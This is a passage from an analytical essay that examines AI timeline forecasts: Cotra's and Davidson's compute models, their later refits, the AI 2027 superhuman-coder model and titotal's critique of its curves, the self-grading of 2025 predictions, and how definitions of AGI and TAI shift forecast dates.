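The new rate of software progress is also fitted. Crox kept Davidson's return of 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4-fold a year so that the model would match Epoch AI's estimate of threefold growth a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). He did not measure how fast research inputs had grown, and the threefold estimate is itself an uncertain residual.

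Crox and Alexander therefore got the date of 2030 by refitting the model after seeing five years of data. They then compared its output with current opinion. Current forecasters use many of the same estimates from Epoch AI, so their agreement with the refitted model is weak evidence for it. We can't test the model's structure independently until effective compute reaches the threshold and we see whether the predicted capabilities appear.

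### Was the starting level a guess?

The requirement also depends on how efficient algorithms were in 2020. In a comment on Alexander's retrospective, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra had judged this partly by comparing machines with their biological counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons suggested that human designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than nature's, give or take one. Alexander repeated the point in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it.

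The same comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but algorithms improve a great deal in 20 years. Over that time, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 100 if it halves every three years, as Cotra assumes, and by more than nine orders of magnitude if it falls threefold a year. The comparisons therefore cannot establish the starting level to within a few orders of magnitude.

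The objection does not apply to all of Cotra's evidence. She also compared the neural networks of the time with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation, and judged that the best networks were somewhat more capable than bees. That comparison would have come out differently in 2000. But it relied on her impression of how clever two very different things seemed, and she used her judgement to combine it with the other evidence into a final adjustment of one order of magnitude.

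A correct date would not show that Cotra was right about how good algorithms were in 2020. If they were better than Cotra assumed but improved more slowly, the date could be the same.

### Did the structure survive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the whole method was unreliable. He distrusted the biological comparisons and expected researchers to find new approaches that would not count as algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened. He accepts that reasoning models changed the trend in time horizons in 2024, but considers the change too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

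A critic on the discussion forum LessWrong disputed this, arguing that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. These models become more capable by using more computation when they run. The critic said this had made a big difference to the speed of progress and that Cotra's model did not include it. Another commenter defended Cotra, arguing that longer reasoning had provided something like two years of progress almost free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so training compute would still determine the long-run trend.

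Both views are compatible with the data so far. A single gain worth two years matters much less to a forecast for 2052 than to one for 2028. But if such gains keep coming, a model that leaves them out will keep predicting dates that are too late.

The critic also argues that a single wildly wrong factor can ruin an estimate made by multiplying several rough guesses. Such estimates often work because some guesses are too high and others too low. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two (0.30 orders of magnitude), in random directions, the typical error of the product is only √5 × 0.30 = 0.67 orders of magnitude, a factor of 4.7. The critic thinks the evolution hypothesis was a wildly wrong factor, since most of the computation it counts takes place in the brains of nematode worms. In the critic's view, a method that produces such an answer shouldn't be trusted elsewhere.

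Alexander anticipates the objection and argues that the extreme hypotheses hardly affect the result, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the median barely moves if only the most plausible one is kept. But the median is then reliable only if that hypothesis is about right. The disagreement is over whether a person can make useful guesses about a quantity this poorly understood, and growth rates since 2020 provide no evidence about that.

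### How the AI 2027 timelines model worked

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* forecasts a milestone that should be easier to check, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods projects when METR's measured time horizon will reach a level chosen to mark a superhuman coder, instead of estimating the compute required.

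The forecasters allowed for several growth curves. On the exponential curve, every doubling of the horizon takes the same time. On the faster curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. However large n is, the total never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months.

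| Doublings needed | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

As a result, the date depends little on the data, which is one of titotal's main criticisms. If today's systems had a horizon a thousand times shorter than METR measured (about ten doublings), the faster curve would reach a milestone ten doublings away only 11 months later.

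The model then assumed that AI was already speeding up algorithmic research slightly and that this effect would grow steadily until the superhuman coder arrived. This implies that progress was slower in the past, when AI helped less. titotal extended the model's curves backwards and found that they did not match METR's earlier measurements.

### How several curves can fit the same points

titotal also drew very different growth curves through the few horizon measurements available, and showed that all of them fitted reasonably well. A simple example shows why this is easy. Suppose the next doubling on the faster curve will take five months. The four before it then took 5.6, 6.2, 6.9 and 7.6 months, a total of 26.2. An exponential curve with a doubling time of 6.55 months passes through the same horizons at the beginning and end of that period.

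Halfway through those four doublings, the two curves differ by about 16%, far less than METR's error bars, so its measurements can't be used to distinguish the curves. But the next ten doublings take 66 months on the exponential curve and 33 on the faster one. Ten doublings would raise a horizon of 15 minutes to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks.

Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that the faster curve came from an argument, not from the fit. People can do tasks of almost any length, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no limit on its time horizon, and to reach that point the horizon would at some stage have to grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

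That is a reasonable argument for some upward bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend would begin or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 100 months instead of 50. Epoch AI found that the acceleration since 2024 fits a one-time change to a new constant rate about as well as it fits the faster curve.

Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms, and the resulting corrections made one version's median forecast more than two years later. In December 2025 the project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had. The project attributed most of this change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's later finding of rapid acceleration at Anthropic may support a higher estimate.

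### Who graded the predictions for 2025?

*AI 2027* also made predictions for 2025, the first year it covered. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and found that the quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later revised this estimate to "more like 75%".

At 65% of the predicted pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If everything continued at 65%, that milestone would arrive in about March 2028, and at 75% in about November 2027. A forecast with such a short timeline can therefore be substantially wrong about the pace and still miss the date by only about a year.

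The forecasters deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to grade and for reporting a result below 100%. But they chose how to weight the predictions and how to convert different kinds into a single pace, and the revision from 65% to 75% shows that the result depends partly on such choices. Outside graders could score the same predictions with a rule fixed in advance.

The grade is also a weak test of the model's most disputed assumption, that AI will greatly speed up research. In the scenario, AI gives only modest help with research in 2025 and the large speed-up begins later, so the predictions for 2025 depended mostly on ordinary growth. A forecaster who rejected the speed-up entirely could have made similar predictions for that year.

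### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast date can be wrong because of its inputs, the relation between inputs and capability, the threshold, or the way people measure the outcome. Errors in the inputs and the threshold interact, because the wait is the distance to the threshold divided by the yearly growth. If the threshold is four orders of magnitude too high, the forecast date is about 12 years too late when effective compute grows 2.2-fold a year (0.34 orders of magnitude), but only 3.9 years too late when it grows 10.7-fold. The threshold therefore accounts for more of the error if it is corrected before the inputs than if it is corrected after them, and no single percentage can divide the error between the two. In Crox's runs the threshold makes the larger difference in either order, but this is a result about his model and does not establish that his lower threshold is right.

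Later data have clearly corrected only the inputs to the two compute models, Cotra's and Davidson's. Effective compute grew faster than both assumed, at least by the usual way of estimating it. The *AI 2027* model was open to a different kind of error, because it took the horizon trend as given and added a curve and a research speed-up. Both additions are part of the relation between inputs and capability, and the project's main revision was to the speed-up.

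Cotra's and Davidson's relation has been tested less. Crox warned that algorithmic efficiency might not act as a multiplier on compute. He also calculated that his central scenario would reach full automation by about 2030 even if AI did not speed up its own development, and that this feedback would bring the date forward by only one or two years. An arrival around 2030 would therefore do little to confirm the feedback, which is Davidson's main addition to the model.

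Differences in which outcome people are forecasting can matter more than all of this. Alexander writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), while Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), which she defined by its effect on economic growth. A system could match human professionals at every cognitive task before the economy grew any faster, so someone can expect AGI within a few years and still think 2050 is a reasonable median for TAI.

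The superforecasters' answers in the tournament depended heavily on how advanced AI was defined. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, but gave TAI, which the survey defined as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous record, only a 3.75% chance. They also answered two questions about AGI inconsistently. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072.

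Whether AI has met Davidson's definition is even harder to observe. In his model, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to use AI and could do so within a year, even if they haven't yet done it. Two people could therefore look at the same AI systems in 2030 and disagree about whether his forecast had come true.
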